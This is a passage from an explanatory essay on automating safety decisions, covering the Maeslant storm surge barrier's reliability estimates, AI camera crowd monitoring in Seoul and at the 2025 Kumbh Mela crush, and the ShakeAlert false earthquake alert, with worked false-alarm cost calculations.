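This calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. If a technician makes the same mistake on all 60, the spares don't help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause disables several redundant parts at once. As an example of a human error that is hard to model, Walraven describes a case where all the bolts had been tightened too hard. Waasdorp reports that nobody tested one pump after maintenance, and it turned out to be broken when it was needed. People still maintain the machinery even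 though the decision to close the barrier is automated.

The official numbers have changed a great deal.

| Year | Probability of failure to close | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1/1,000 | Design requirement |
| 2003 | About 1/10 | New estimate by the consultancy NRG |
| 2006 | 1/100 | Relaxed requirement |

Mooyaart gives two reasons why NRG's estimate was 100 times worse than the design requirement. The designers had assumed a single failure probability for all the software. NRG assigned a probability to each software task, and the lowest possible value for one task was higher than the designers' total. The designers had also assumed a first-rate safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up.

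The barrier's reliability was still in dispute in 2006. In April, the computer scientists Groote and Verhoef asked in a Dutch trade paper how reliable it was. (Groote also co-wrote the 2025 work on BesW.) Horvath and colleagues gave a second opinion on the failure probability in June. Rijkswaterstaat had concluded that the barrier could not reach a failure probability of 1/1,000 and looked into what a weaker requirement would cost. At 1/100, the Netherlands would have to raise only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes, so the agency relaxed the requirement.

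To cut the barrier's failure probability from 1/10 to 1/100, Rijkswaterstaat gave people a role in closures again. It formalised repairs by staff of hardware and software faults during a closure, and it began to plan maintenance according to risk. The official analysis now subtracts the failures that people are expected to fix. Waasdorp reports that the fault tree gives a failure probability of 0.07 before this subtraction. (Another passage in the thesis has 0.7, apparently a slip.) If human repair reduces 0.07 to the required 0.01, it prevents six out of every seven failures.

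The 1989 argument for computer control was therefore sound for deciding when to close the barrier, but not for the whole closure. A computer is better than people at comparing a forecast with the 3.0-metre threshold every ten minutes for decades. But the barrier can't meet its requirement without people who can fix problems such as a jammed dock door.

It may not meet the requirement even with them. Mooyaart reports that regular assessments have often found that the barrier misses the 1/100 requirement, and that Rijkswaterstaat's own reliability experts think the analysis leaves out important ways the barrier could fail. Failure to close accounts for more than 70% of the estimated flood frequency in Rotterdam.

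### What the analysis left out

Waasdorp listed 58 events missing from the official analysis. They include a pandemic that leaves the barrier short of staff, the loss of knowledge when experienced engineers retire, and a hidden common cause that disables redundant systems. He compiled the list alone, without operational expertise, and presents it as a starting point for experts.

He then looked more closely at three problems. First, the analysis omits or underestimates some events. Second, the fault tree mostly assumes that parts fail at the same rate however old they are. Third, the success rates for human repairs are based on assumptions, and nobody has checked them against how the barrier's operators perform.

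The third problem is the most relevant to the case for automation. Waasdorp modelled the barrier with operators at three levels of training, assuming a failure probability of 0.01 for nominal training. The probability fell to 0.004 with highly trained operators and rose to 0.09 with poorly trained ones. These figures are rough because they come from the general rates in THERP, but they suggest that a poorly trained crew could undo most of the improvement since 2003.

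Waasdorp asked four experts how much each of the omitted events would add to the risk. Their answers differed widely. One gave negative numbers for some human decisions, believing that people make the closure more reliable. Combining all the estimates produces a failure probability between 0.31 and 0.39, but he warns against taking this literally because the method treats overlapping events as independent.

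A consultancy has argued that the analysis can leave some events out because cautious estimates elsewhere already cover them. Waasdorp replies that caution about known failures cannot account for unknown ones. He is right that nobody can tell whether the margin from those estimates is large enough. The barrier has never closed in a storm as severe as the one it was designed for, and the fault tree uses the same failure probability for every storm.

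### What a needless closure costs

Rijkswaterstaat could miss fewer surges by setting the threshold much lower, but the barrier would then close more often. Each closure blocks the port, which CGI says costs millions of euros, and adds inspection and maintenance work.

Closing the barrier can even contribute to a flood, because the Rhine keeps flowing behind it. *Storm surge barrier performance*, a study of extreme water levels at Rotterdam, ranks the combinations of barrier state and weather that matter most. The first is an operational failure during a once-in-100-years storm, and the second is a successful closure while an extreme river discharge builds up behind the gates.

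Reopening is therefore a safety function too. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026), a review of the flood standards, notes that the law limits the probability that a barrier will fail to close each time it needs to, but sets no limit for failing to open. The review recommends measurable requirements for opening where it matters.

Rijkswaterstaat accepts far more false alarms when their consequences are minor. It uses a separate forecasting model to decide when maintenance crews can work safely at the barrier. Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues tested that model on 16 years of forecasts and found that 33.1% of its outcomes were false alarms. Crews would lose some working time with each of these, whereas a false alarm in BOS would shut the port.

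### Why other cities cannot simply copy it

BOS's only task is to predict whether the water will rise above a fixed level at two places. The prediction depends on wind, tide and river flow. Engineers understand the physics of all three well and can compare it with long records. Few city systems have such a narrow task. Even so, CGI needed more than 2,500 pages of design requirements and 400,000 lines of code to build BOS.

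Automation is also much safer here because the danger develops slowly. The team can reach the barrier before the water does, watch each step and repair what breaks. A system that has to act within seconds cannot rely on people to fix six out of seven failures.

Mooyaart explains that the closing level is also set below the level at which the dikes behind the barrier would fail, partly to allow for forecast errors. A surge slightly higher than predicted should not flood the city. That margin will shrink as the sea rises. Mooyaart calculates that a rise of about 25 centimetres could make it economically worthwhile to cut the allowed probability of a failure to close by a factor of ten.

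Rijkswaterstaat has not automated all its barriers this way. Dutch Water Sector reported in 2018 that the agency closes the Eastern Scheldt Barrier manually when it expects a surge of more than 3 metres, and that it had done so 27 times. That barrier has 62 gates, and one broken gate has little effect on the water behind it, according to the agency's 2026 review. At the Maeslant Barrier, one gate stuck in its dock would leave about half the channel open.

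## Can a crowd be managed without people?

A crowd can become deadly much faster than a storm surge, which is an argument for letting a machine act. But the machine would have to rely on a count of people, and counting a crowd accurately is much harder than measuring a water level.

Two crowd crushes dominate the debate. On 29 October 2022, 159 people died in a narrow, sloping alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, hours after callers first warned the police about the crowd. Seoul now uses AI cameras to monitor crowds in such places. On 29 January 2025, a crush killed at least 37 people at the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival in the Indian city of Prayagraj, where AI cameras were already in use.

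### How a crush forms

Many crowd disasters involve neither a stampede nor panic, according to *Saving Human Lives* (2014), although news reports usually describe them that way. Once people stand so close that their bodies touch, every small movement pushes a neighbour, who pushes the next one. These forces can add up until people cannot expand their chests to breathe. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012), an analysis of the crush at the Love Parade music festival in Germany, identifies this compressive asphyxia as a cause of death there and in many other crowd disasters.

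Crowd density is the number of people per square metre. Flow is the number who pass through each metre of width per second, and it equals density times speed. If 2 people per square metre walk at 1 metre per second, the flow is 2. If the density rises to 5 and the speed drops to 0.2 metres per second, the flow is only 1, so a more crowded passage may let fewer people through.

In an invented example, a passage of 160 square metres holds 320 people, or 2 per square metre. Six people enter each second and four leave, so the passage gains two people a second and reaches 800 people, or 5 per square metre, in four minutes. If a gate at the exit closes by mistake, the passage gains six people a second and reaches that density in 80 seconds, even if nobody pushes or panics.

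Real crowds get worse faster than this. *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, by Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, analyses video of a crush on 12 January 2006 during the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. The flow fell by a factor of three or more where the local density passed 6 people per square metre. A threefold drop would cut the outflow in the invented passage from 4 people a second to about 1.3, and the density would then rise by one person per square metre every 34 seconds instead of every 80.

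Density also varies within the passage, and Helbing and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the highest local density is about twice the average. Even with the exit open, the average reaches 3 people per square metre after 80 seconds, so one spot may by then have 6 people per square metre.

### Warning signs that people miss

The Hajj video covers the area in front of a 44-metre-wide entrance to the Jamarat Bridge, where pilgrims throw stones at pillars. The crowd moved smoothly until 11:53, when the flow dropped below 0.8 people per metre per second and stop-and-go waves began. At 12:19 the movement became irregular. People were so tightly packed that the crowd carried them in all directions, and some fell. Helbing and colleagues call this "crowd turbulence". The accident began about ten minutes later.

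They found that density alone could not identify the dangerous moment. They proposed a measure they call pressure:

P = ρ × Var(V)

Here ρ is the density and Var(V) is the variance of the speeds, which is high when people move erratically. Turbulence began when P passed 0.02 per second squared. At that threshold, with 8 people per square metre, speeds typically vary by only 5 centimetres per second, which an operator watching a wall of screens is unlikely to notice. The researchers found the stop-and-go waves by playing the video at ten times its normal speed, and they consider live viewing a poor way to spot critical conditions.

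Software is therefore better suited than people to detecting this kind of danger. It could have raised an alarm from the drop in flow more than 30 minutes before the 2006 accident, or from the pressure ten minutes before. But both thresholds come from one place on one day, and their values depend on the size of the area over which the software averages, so a city could not simply copy the 0.02 pressure threshold. The paper's only comparison is with the 2005 Hajj, when the pressure at the same spot stayed lower and no accident happened.

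The time available also varies. At the Love Parade, turbulence was visible around a pole from 16:34 and across almost the whole width of the ramp by 16:53. Helbing and colleagues say that even large numbers of security staff can hardly control turbulence once it starts. The useful actions all come before that point. *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (2008) recommends running pedestrian facilities well below their maximum capacity, because a drop in flow raises the density further.

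The Saudi authorities followed similar advice for the next Hajj. They made the streets one-way, scheduled the pilgrims' routes, left no room for crowds to gather on the plaza and enlarged the pillars so that more people could throw stones at once. They also used software to count pilgrims in surveillance camera footage. That Hajj passed safely with more pilgrims, but the counting was one of many changes, and most of the others would have worked without sensors.

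### How a machine counts a crowd

A density reading is a count of people divided by an area. If 400 people stand on 80 square metres, the density is 5 people per square metre, but if an engineer has entered the area as 100 square metres, the reading will be 4 even when the count is perfect.

Cities can count a crowd in several ways. A head detector is a learned model that finds and counts individual heads in an image, and it works best when the heads are large and separate. A density-map network is a learned model for crowds in which heads overlap. Engineers train it on images in which people have marked every head with a dot. It learns to give each pixel a value so that the values in a small patch around each person add up to one. Adding up the values in any part of the image gives the number of people there.

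Helbing and colleagues used the same idea to turn positions into densities, although their software found the people with conventional image processing. Their formula for the density at a point r is:

ρ(r) = Σ exp(−d² / R²) / (πR²)

The sum runs over everyone nearby, d is each person's distance from r, and R sets how widely each person's contribution to the density is spread. With R at 1 metre, they found local densities above 10 people per square metre. A large R gives the ordinary average, which hides such dense spots. Two systems with alarms set at 5 people per square metre can therefore respond to quite different crowds if they use different values of R.

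LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses, so it works in the dark, but it cannot detect a person hidden behind another. Phone data shows roughly how many people are in a district, but usually not whether they are spread over ten streets or packed into one alley.

Helbing and colleagues report that their software is about 95% accurate, after calibrating it against manual counts and testing it in field experiments. That figure is close to a best case because the camera was fixed and recorded around midday. Halloween crowds gather at night, in costumes that may hide their heads. Software trained to count people can also fail in scenes unlike its training images, for example by counting lanterns as heads or missing people who are lying down. Press reports on the systems in Seoul and Prayagraj give the number of cameras but no error rates.

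Occlusion, in which one person hides another from the camera, increases with density, so a counter that is accurate in a half-empty street can become less accurate just as the street becomes dangerous. Suppose darkness and occlusion make the counter miss 20% of the people in the invented passage. It then measures a true density of 6.25 as 5, and the alarm comes about a minute and a half late, after the flow has collapsed. More cameras of the same kind would not necessarily help, because darkness affects all of them at once, which makes this another common-cause failure.

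### What Seoul automated

For Halloween 2026, Seoul monitored 14 nightlife areas with 361 AI cameras, according to The Korea Times' *AI, drones guard nightlife districts as Seoul ramps up Halloween safety measures* (2026). The software uses AI to estimate crowd density and automatically alerts the city, police and fire control rooms when the estimate reaches a fixed threshold of 5 to 6 people per square metre.

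People then decide what to do. Yongsan, the district that includes Itaewon, combines camera data with subway arrivals and other city data in a four-stage congestion index. When the density passes a threshold, staff check the live footage before they act (*Yongsan to deploy 2,550 personnel in Itaewon*, The Korea Times, 2026). In Geray's terms, this is a human-in-the-loop system.

Announcements may be more automatic. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Never again* (2026) reports that the authorities planned to use an AI density system for warnings in Hongdae, another nightlife district, but does not specify whether a person approves each warning. Yongsan planned 20 safety broadcasts an hour at peak times.

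According to the same article, the city's highest level, "serious", is 5 to 6 people per square metre, which seems late for an automatic alert. If the figure is an average over the camera's view, some spots may already have 10 people per square metre. Even if it is a local density, it is close to the density at which the Hajj crowd stopped flowing properly.

Suppose staff at the invented passageway need three minutes to check the picture, radio a team and put up a barrier at the entrance. If the alarm goes off at a density of 5, the density passes 6 long before the barrier is up, but if it goes off at 3, the barrier is up a minute before the density reaches 6. Removing the person who checks the picture might save 30 seconds, while lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 gains 160 seconds. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms, but staff would only have to look at a screen for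 each one.

Yongsan's lower stages may provide this earlier warning. As an intermediate step in the 2025 plan, the city would also make pedestrians around Itaewon's World Food Street walk one way if the crowd passed the "alert" level, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul government to implement special safety plan for Halloween crowds* (2025). At "severe", the city would consider having trains skip Itaewon Station.

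### Halloween in Seoul

The most useful change between 2025 and 2026 may have been to restrict traffic without waiting for a measurement of the crowd. In 2025, the authorities assessed the crowd after it had arrived and restricted traffic on Itaewon's main road at 10.40pm. In 2026, they restricted it from 6pm, before the peak, according to The Straits Times' *Costumes, drug scare and tributes to victims mark Halloween weekend in Seoul* (2026). The crowd was predictable because Halloween fell on a Saturday that year.

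At 9pm that night, up to 157,000 people were in Hongdae and Itaewon, more than twice the recent average in each district. Police told people to keep moving, separated those walking in opposite directions and put up barricades. Trains on Line 6 skipped Itaewon from 11.47pm until the end of service. No major incidents had been reported by the next morning. Hongdae had also drawn as many as 105,000 people during the 2025 Halloween period.

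This is a good result, but it does not show that the cameras work. The Straits Times does not attribute any of these decisions to an automatic alert, and most crowded nights end without a crush anyway. As with Longgang's typhoon agent, an evaluation would need to count false alerts and missed dangers.

Seoul used the cameras alongside people. It assigned 3,271 officials, police officers, firefighters and safety stewards to the 14 areas, about nine for every camera. Of these, 1,620 were assigned to Itaewon. If they had all been on duty at 9pm, when the district held up to 32,000 visitors, there would have been about one for every 20 visitors. The police separately planned to deploy 4,594 officers between 23 October and 1 November, according to The Straits Times' *Seoul police to mobilise 4,600 for crowd safety measures during Halloween festivities*. The police and city totals probably overlap.

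### The Kumbh Mela crush

The Kumbh Mela was a much harder test. Organisers expected about 400 million visitors over six weeks on a 4,000-hectare site at the confluence of two rivers. The police had about 2,750 cameras, about 250 of them with AI, according to The Tribune's *AI-based surveillance to boost safety of pilgrims at Maha Kumbh* (2025). Krishnan (2025), in *India*, a same-day report for Deutsche Welle, put the number with AI at over 300. Even if 300 AI cameras had been spread evenly, each would have had to cover about 13 hectares. The police placed cameras at busy points, but crowd estimates for the rest of the site depended on interpolation.

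Before the crush, Amit Kumar, the police officer in charge of the control centre, described some of the difficulties in Gulf News' *India uses AI to stop stampedes at Kumbh Mela* (2025). Some cameras could not see whole bodies, so the software had to count heads or torsos. The police checked the totals against data from railways and bus operators. This check can reveal an error in the estimate of total attendance, but not a wrong reading at a single junction.

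Kumar also said the alarm threshold was higher than in other countries because people in the West want more personal space. He said the standard elsewhere was "three people per square foot" and India could go "several times higher". Three people per square foot is 32 per square metre, which is physically impossible, so he probably meant three per square metre. Twice that is six per square metre, the density at which crowd flow at the Hajj collapsed.

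The idea that thresholds should vary has some merit. Helbing and colleagues had to scale their densities by 0.7 to match a standard curve, which they attribute to differences in average body size between countries. But tolerance for crowding doesn't help once people can't move, and raising the threshold for people who tolerate it makes the alarm go off closer to the density at which they can't move.

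An alert also had to pass through several groups of people. Nearly 400 staff in the control centre watched the screens and reported what they saw to radio teams covering 13 sections of the site. The radio teams told the police on the ground, who then had to reach the spot.

The crush happened in the early hours of 29 January, one of the festival's main bathing days, as pilgrims pressed towards the point where the rivers meet. A witness told Krishnan that people were being flattened at about 1.45am and that many women and children had been asleep there. The state's chief minister said it began when pilgrims tried to jump over barricades. Another visitor blamed the authorities for closing more than 28 bridges to the river and reserving them for VIPs. If his unconfirmed claim is right, people did what the faulty gate does in the invented passage.

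The best-known account of the technology's role comes from Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025), in which a senior official, speaking anonymously, said the AI cameras had sent timely alerts from every junction but there were too few police on the ground to prevent the jam. A police official added that while officers rushed to the river confluence, another crush began across the river, where few officers were left to control it.

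This account is plausible. The festival had over 40,000 police officers, so the shortage would have been in particular places rather than overall, and a faster alert does not get an officer through a dense crowd. But the only evidence that the alerts were "timely" is the word of an official with a reason to defend the system. Kumar's account, that pilgrims breached barriers and that nobody expected so many, is compatible with good alerts that came too late to use. Comparing the time of each alert with the crowd density on the video would show whether the alerts came in time.

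After the crush, the police made more frequent and more forceful announcements. Kumar said his team would review the alarm thresholds once the festival ended, but he did not say any of them had been wrong.

### How many people died?

The state first reported at least 30 deaths and later confirmed 37. A BBC Hindi investigation (BBC, 2025) verified 82, using documents, photographs and interviews with families. Among the 45 deaths beyond the official count, it found one family that had received the full compensation of 2.5 million rupees, 26 cases in which police had paid 500,000 rupees in cash, and 18 deaths with no payment.

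The BBC also identified four crush sites, whereas the chief minister acknowledged one. Some families had to sign documents that blamed the deaths on health problems. The BBC's figure is the more credible minimum because it is based on individual cases, and the state had not released a list of victims when the BBC published.

The number of crush sites matters as much as the death toll in judging the technology. Officials who count only the crush at the river confluence can credit the cameras with detecting it, but if there were four sites, they would have to show that the system raised an alert for each one. Relatives of five people who died near one gate, 3 to 4 kilometres from the confluence, said they sat with the bodies from morning until evening. Even if the cameras detected that crush, these families did not get the help they needed.

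A three-member judicial commission was supposed to report within a month. Its tasks include finding the causes and examining how the festival, the district and the health services worked together (Hindustan Times, *Mahakumbh stampede*). In January 2026 it was still recording statements, and the state defended the latest extension in court (Hindustan Times, *Finalise compensation for Mahakumbh stampede victim within 30 days*, 2026). In April, when the official toll was still 37, the court ruled that families should receive compensation without waiting for the commission (The Indian Express, *Dispose of ex gratia claims within 30 days of filing*, 2026).

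### Which actions could be automatic?

The software in Seoul and Prayagraj mainly warns people. It could also change signs, play announcements, make trains skip a station or move gates. The table shows what each action would do if the count were wrong.

| Action | Count too high | Count too low | Could it run unattended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to staff | Staff check a picture needlessly | Staff learn of the danger late | Yes |
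| Signs and announcements | People take a detour, perhaps into another crowd | People keep coming | Yes, for simple fixed messages |
| Trains skip a station | Arriving passengers walk further, and departing ones are stuck | Trains keep adding people | Only with a person's approval |
| Close an entrance | A queue builds up outside | People keep entering | Only with staff at the gate |
| Close an exit | The passage fills within minutes | The exit stays open, which is safer | No |

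Messages such as "keep right" or "keep moving" do little harm when the street is half empty, but messages about where to go are riskier. *Stadium stampede Inquiry commission blames organisers senior police officials for tragedy* (The Week, 2025) reports that an inquiry into a 2025 stadium crush in India blamed the organisers for misleading announcements that set off a panic and for failing to regulate entry at the gates. People made those mistakes, so human control doesn't guarantee safety. But a computer with an inaccurate crowd count could send the same wrong message to every loudspeaker at once.

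When a train skips a station, its passengers can get off at the next one, but nobody waiting at the skipped station can leave on it. Suppose that early in the evening each train brings 500 people and takes away 100. Skipping the station would then leave 400 fewer people in the district per train. Near the end of service, a train might bring 100 and take away 500, so skipping the station would leave 400 more. The crowd density could be the same in both cases, so a system would also need to track which way people are travelling, which the ticket gates can show, and whether the platform is filling up.

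Closing an entrance protects the people inside but puts those outside at risk. If 100 people are already waiting in a 100-square-metre forecourt outside a closed gate and six more arrive every second, the density reaches five people per square metre in 67 seconds. Somebody has to stop the arrivals further back before the gate closes. Barriers may also fail, as they did at the Kumbh.

An automatic system should never close an exit because of a crowd count. If the system loses its sensors or power, the exit should unlock, which gives this part of the system a clear safe state. Opening an extra exit is usually safe too, but the system still needs data on the area beyond it, because in a city an exit often leads into another crowded street.

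## What happens when a system reacts to something that did not occur?

When crowd-monitoring software in Seoul raises a false alarm, someone checks the camera footage and takes no action. Strong shaking can arrive seconds after an earthquake warning system's first reading, so the system alerts phones, and in some places slows trains, before anyone has checked whether the ground is moving. On 4 December 2025, the system on the US west coast sent out a warning for an earthquake in Nevada that never happened.

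### How a warning can arrive before the shaking

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of waves. P-waves travel through rock at roughly 6 kilometres per second and rarely do damage. S-waves, which do most of the damage, travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second. Data travels far faster than either, so a sensor near the source can detect the P-waves in time for the system to warn a distant city before the S-waves get there.

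The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs such a system, ShakeAlert, in California, Oregon and Washington. It has nearly 1,700 stations in those states and also uses data from Nevada (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). The software works out where an earthquake began from when the waves reach several stations, estimates its magnitude from how much the ground moves, and then predicts how strongly each place will shake.

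Magnitude measures an earthquake's size at its source, while intensity describes the shaking at one place, on a scale from I to XII. According to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*, the MyShake phone app sends warnings for earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.5 to places where the expected intensity is III (weak shaking) or more. The government's Wireless Emergency Alerts require magnitude 5.0 and intensity IV (light shaking).

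When a real earthquake struck near Willits, California, on 24 June 2026, there was little time to warn people. ShakeAlert sent its first message 5.5 seconds after the earthquake began, according to its log (ShakeAlert, 2026). By then the S-waves had travelled about 19 kilometres, so people closer than that got no warning, while someone 100 kilometres away could have had up to 23 seconds. The first magnitude estimate, 5.7, was the closest to the actual magnitude of 5.6. The estimate rose to 6.1 after 17 seconds and ended at 5.8.

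Waiting for more data does help in other cases. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, analysed a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024. It began far from most sensors, and the first estimate, after 15 seconds, was only magnitude 5.6. People still had up to 5 to 55 seconds, depending on where they were, before potentially damaging shaking. One of the algorithms treats an earthquake as a single point, and another looks for the stretch of fault that has broken. Both follow rules that people wrote, and no AI agent was involved.

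### Braking before anyone can check

BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system, connects its trains to earthquake warnings. BART says its server automatically signals trains to slow down when it calculates a shaking intensity above IV. BART's *October 16* (2025) announced a drill in which trains, which normally run at up to 70 mph, would slow to 27 mph and then stop briefly.

A train that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs about 19 seconds to go from 70 to 27 mph. With 10 seconds of warning, it would be down to 48 mph when the shaking started and would have lost more than half of its kinetic energy. If a dispatcher spent those 10 seconds reading the alert and deciding what to do, the train would still be going at 70 mph. Staff still inspect the tracks afterwards and decide when normal service can resume.

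Metrolink, a commuter railway in southern California, has a similar system on the tracks it owns. During a drill, its crews on tracks owned by other companies received only automated notifications, according to METRO Magazine's *Metrolink Uses Earthquake Safety Technology for Great California ShakeOut*. The same train can therefore brake automatically on one stretch of track and depend on its crew on the next.

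The same warning can open fire-station doors before shaking jams them, send lifts to the nearest floor and shut gas valves. Shutting the valves is the least urgent of these, because a pipe doesn't leak until the shaking breaks it. A valve can usually wait for a sensor in the building to confirm that the ground is moving, whereas a train has to start braking before then.

### The earthquake that never happened

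The false alert went out at 8.07am. It reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 23 kilometres east of Carson City, Nevada, and predicted moderate shaking there and light shaking in Reno (ShakeAlert, 2025). Lin reported for the Los Angeles Times that phones in places including the Sacramento area and the San Francisco Bay Area received it through MyShake and Wireless Emergency Alerts. The Bay Area is about 180 miles from the supposed earthquake. At least one television station reported the earthquake as real, and Lyon County, Nevada, had to ask residents not to call 911, according to 2 News Nevada (2025).

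The USGS quickly cancelled the alert, but people had already been told to drop to the floor. Five minutes after the first message, ShakeAlert's automatic summary still had no location for the earthquake from the national seismic network. This was a clue that the alert was false, but it came far too late for a system that has to warn people within seconds.

The first explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, said in KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'* that something had triggered the system but it wasn't an earthquake. Officials believed that at least four stations had detected ground motion. In January, USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gave a preliminary technical account in which most of this motion did not exist. The software had used data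 from five seismometers:

| Seismometers | Why the readings were false |
|---|---|
| Three | Communications between Reno and the data processing centres malfunctioned |
| One | The instrument itself malfunctioned |
| One | It picked up local noise in an urban area |

Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, had earlier told Graff that a faulty power system at one station contributed. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said that the faulty station had caused data transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data. The January account does not mention the power system, so the link between that fault and the three false readings is unclear.

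Three of the five false readings had the same cause, making this a common-cause failure like the ones the Maeslant Barrier's engineers worry about. Requiring several stations to agree protects against one noisy seismometer, but much less against a bad data link that falsifies readings from three at once. The USGS says its safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient". Lux and colleagues had found a milder version of the problem in the Cape Mendocino earthquake, where a spurious trigger happened to make the estimated location more accurate.

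The AI Incident Database lists the false alert as *Incident 1303*, but the USGS account describes faulty equipment and software that failed to reject its data, and does not mention a learned model. No person sent the alert, unlike Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, which an employee sent.

The USGS account mentions only alerts to phones, and no train or other automatic equipment that reacted. BART's trains should not have slowed, because their threshold is above intensity IV and ShakeAlert predicted only III in Sacramento, which is closer to the reported earthquake than the Bay Area is. The higher threshold for trains would therefore have prevented a needless slowdown, but a false earthquake under Oakland could have exceeded it.

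### What the USGS changed

Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert. This prevents another false alert from the same equipment but could delay the detection of a real earthquake in Nevada. In January, the USGS was still working on changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers without slowing the software down.

SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) says that in March 2026 the agency's automatic reports showed several more earthquakes, of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8, that had not happened. No phones sounded an alarm, and the magnitudes were below the alert thresholds. SFist gives no confirmed cause, so the episode does not show whether the repairs after December had worked.

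The University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026) describes a plan with the USGS to extend ShakeAlert to the state, which would require more stations. The extra stations could reduce both kinds of error. They would detect a real earthquake sooner, and the software could reject readings of strong shaking from a few stations if working stations nearby recorded none.

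### Why most alarms for rare events can be false

Suppose a system checks for a dangerous earthquake every minute. It raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks and catches 95% of real events, and one real event happens each year. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the system raises about 5.26 false alarms a year and 0.95 true ones:

Share of alarms that are true = 0.95 / (0.95 + 5.26) ≈ 15%

A system that is right in 99,999 out of 100,000 quiet minutes still raises mostly false alarms, because there are so many quiet minutes. Catching every real event would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 16%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million quiet minutes would raise it to 64%. If a real event came only once every ten years, the share would be less than 2% at the original false-alarm rate.

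ShakeAlert does much better than this. MyShake said in a post on X, quoted by KQED, that the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and Lux told Graff that the December alert was its first mistaken warning. More than 99% of its alerts have therefore been for real earthquakes. California's many moderate earthquakes raise the number of true alarms. But an earthquake strong enough to damage a particular railway line is much rarer, and one false alert in six years is too few to estimate how often an alarm for such an earthquake would be false.

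### When to act on an alarm that is probably false

A system may be right to act on its alarms even when few of them are true. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, F the harm from acting when there is no danger, and M the harm from failing to act when there is. Assume for now that when the danger is real, acting prevents all of M and does little harm itself.

If the system acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when:

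p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the system should act when:

p > F / (F + M)

Slowing trains can be costly. Hoodline's *East Bay Quake Jolts Commute as BART Slows Systemwide* (2026) reports that BART told riders to expect delays of up to 20 minutes across the system after a real earthquake in February 2026. If 15,000 passengers each lost 20 minutes, they would lose 5,000 hours in total, worth $100,000 at $20 an hour. If a preventable derailment would cost $10 million, the system should brake whenever the probability of one is above about 1%.

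At 15%, braking is clearly worthwhile. Out of 100 alarms, 85 would be false and cost $8.5 million in delays, while the other 15 would prevent $150 million of damage. If the dangerous earthquake came once every ten years and only 1.8% of alarms were true, braking would still just be worthwhile. But if braking then prevented only half the damage, M would fall to $5 million and the threshold would rise to about 2%, so the trains should keep going.

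The same alarm can therefore justify one action but not another. The costs in this table are invented, and M is the harm the action would prevent.

| Action | F | M | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fire-station doors | $100 | $1 million | 0.01% |
| Send lifts to the nearest floor | $500 | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| Slow trains | $100,000 | $10 million | 1% |
| Shut off a district's gas | $5 million | $20 million | 20% |

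Shutting off the gas fails the test at 15%. Homes may lose their heating in winter, and technicians may have to visit each one before turning the gas back on. An action that is harmful in itself needs better evidence, which the gas system can get from a local shaking sensor within seconds. Where a lift stops also matters, because stopping between floors traps the passengers and makes a false alarm much more harmful.

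The rule also depends on how delays are weighed against deaths, which is hard to agree on. Engineers can estimate delays fairly well, but they have to put a value on deaths and guess how many braking would prevent. A small error in these numbers can change the decision when the probability is close to the threshold, but not when the threshold is 1% and the probability is 15%.

### When people stop responding

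The calculation treats every alarm separately, but a false alarm can make people less likely to respond to the next one. Suppose a false phone alert costs $1 million in disruption and a true one prevents $50 million in injuries. An alert is then worth sending if its chance of being true is above about 2%. If each false alert also reduces the benefit of the next true one by 10%, or $5 million, its total cost is $6 million and the threshold rises to 11%. If the reduction is 20%, the threshold is 18%, and an alert with a 15% chance of being true is no longer worth sending.

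Much of the evidence on the size of this effect comes from tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the US where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The effect is large, but casualty records can't show whether people ignored a warning because they remembered earlier false ones.

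In a survey reported in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015), residents of counties with more false warnings were less likely to protect themselves. Their impression of how often warnings were false did not match the actual rate or predict how they responded. The drop in response therefore looks real, but a conscious loss of trust may not explain it. The effect could also differ for earthquake alerts, because dropping under a table takes seconds and is much less disruptive than sheltering from a tornado.

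People also disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. ShakeAlert's record of a single false alert counts only alerts for earthquakes that did not exist. The Willits earthquake was real, but Palma (2026) reports in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* that the alert reached Reno, more than 180 miles away, because the system had overestimated the magnitude. Someone in Reno who felt nothing might reasonably call that a false alarm. MyShake users might say the same of the test alert that woke them at 3.19am in October 2023, seven hours early, because of a time-zone mix-up.

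Rowe told Palma that she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. That is sensible when a false alarm means only a few seconds under a table, but a seismologist is probably more patient with false alarms than most people. A train's brakes work just as well after twenty false alarms, but the operator may get tired of the delays and switch the system off.

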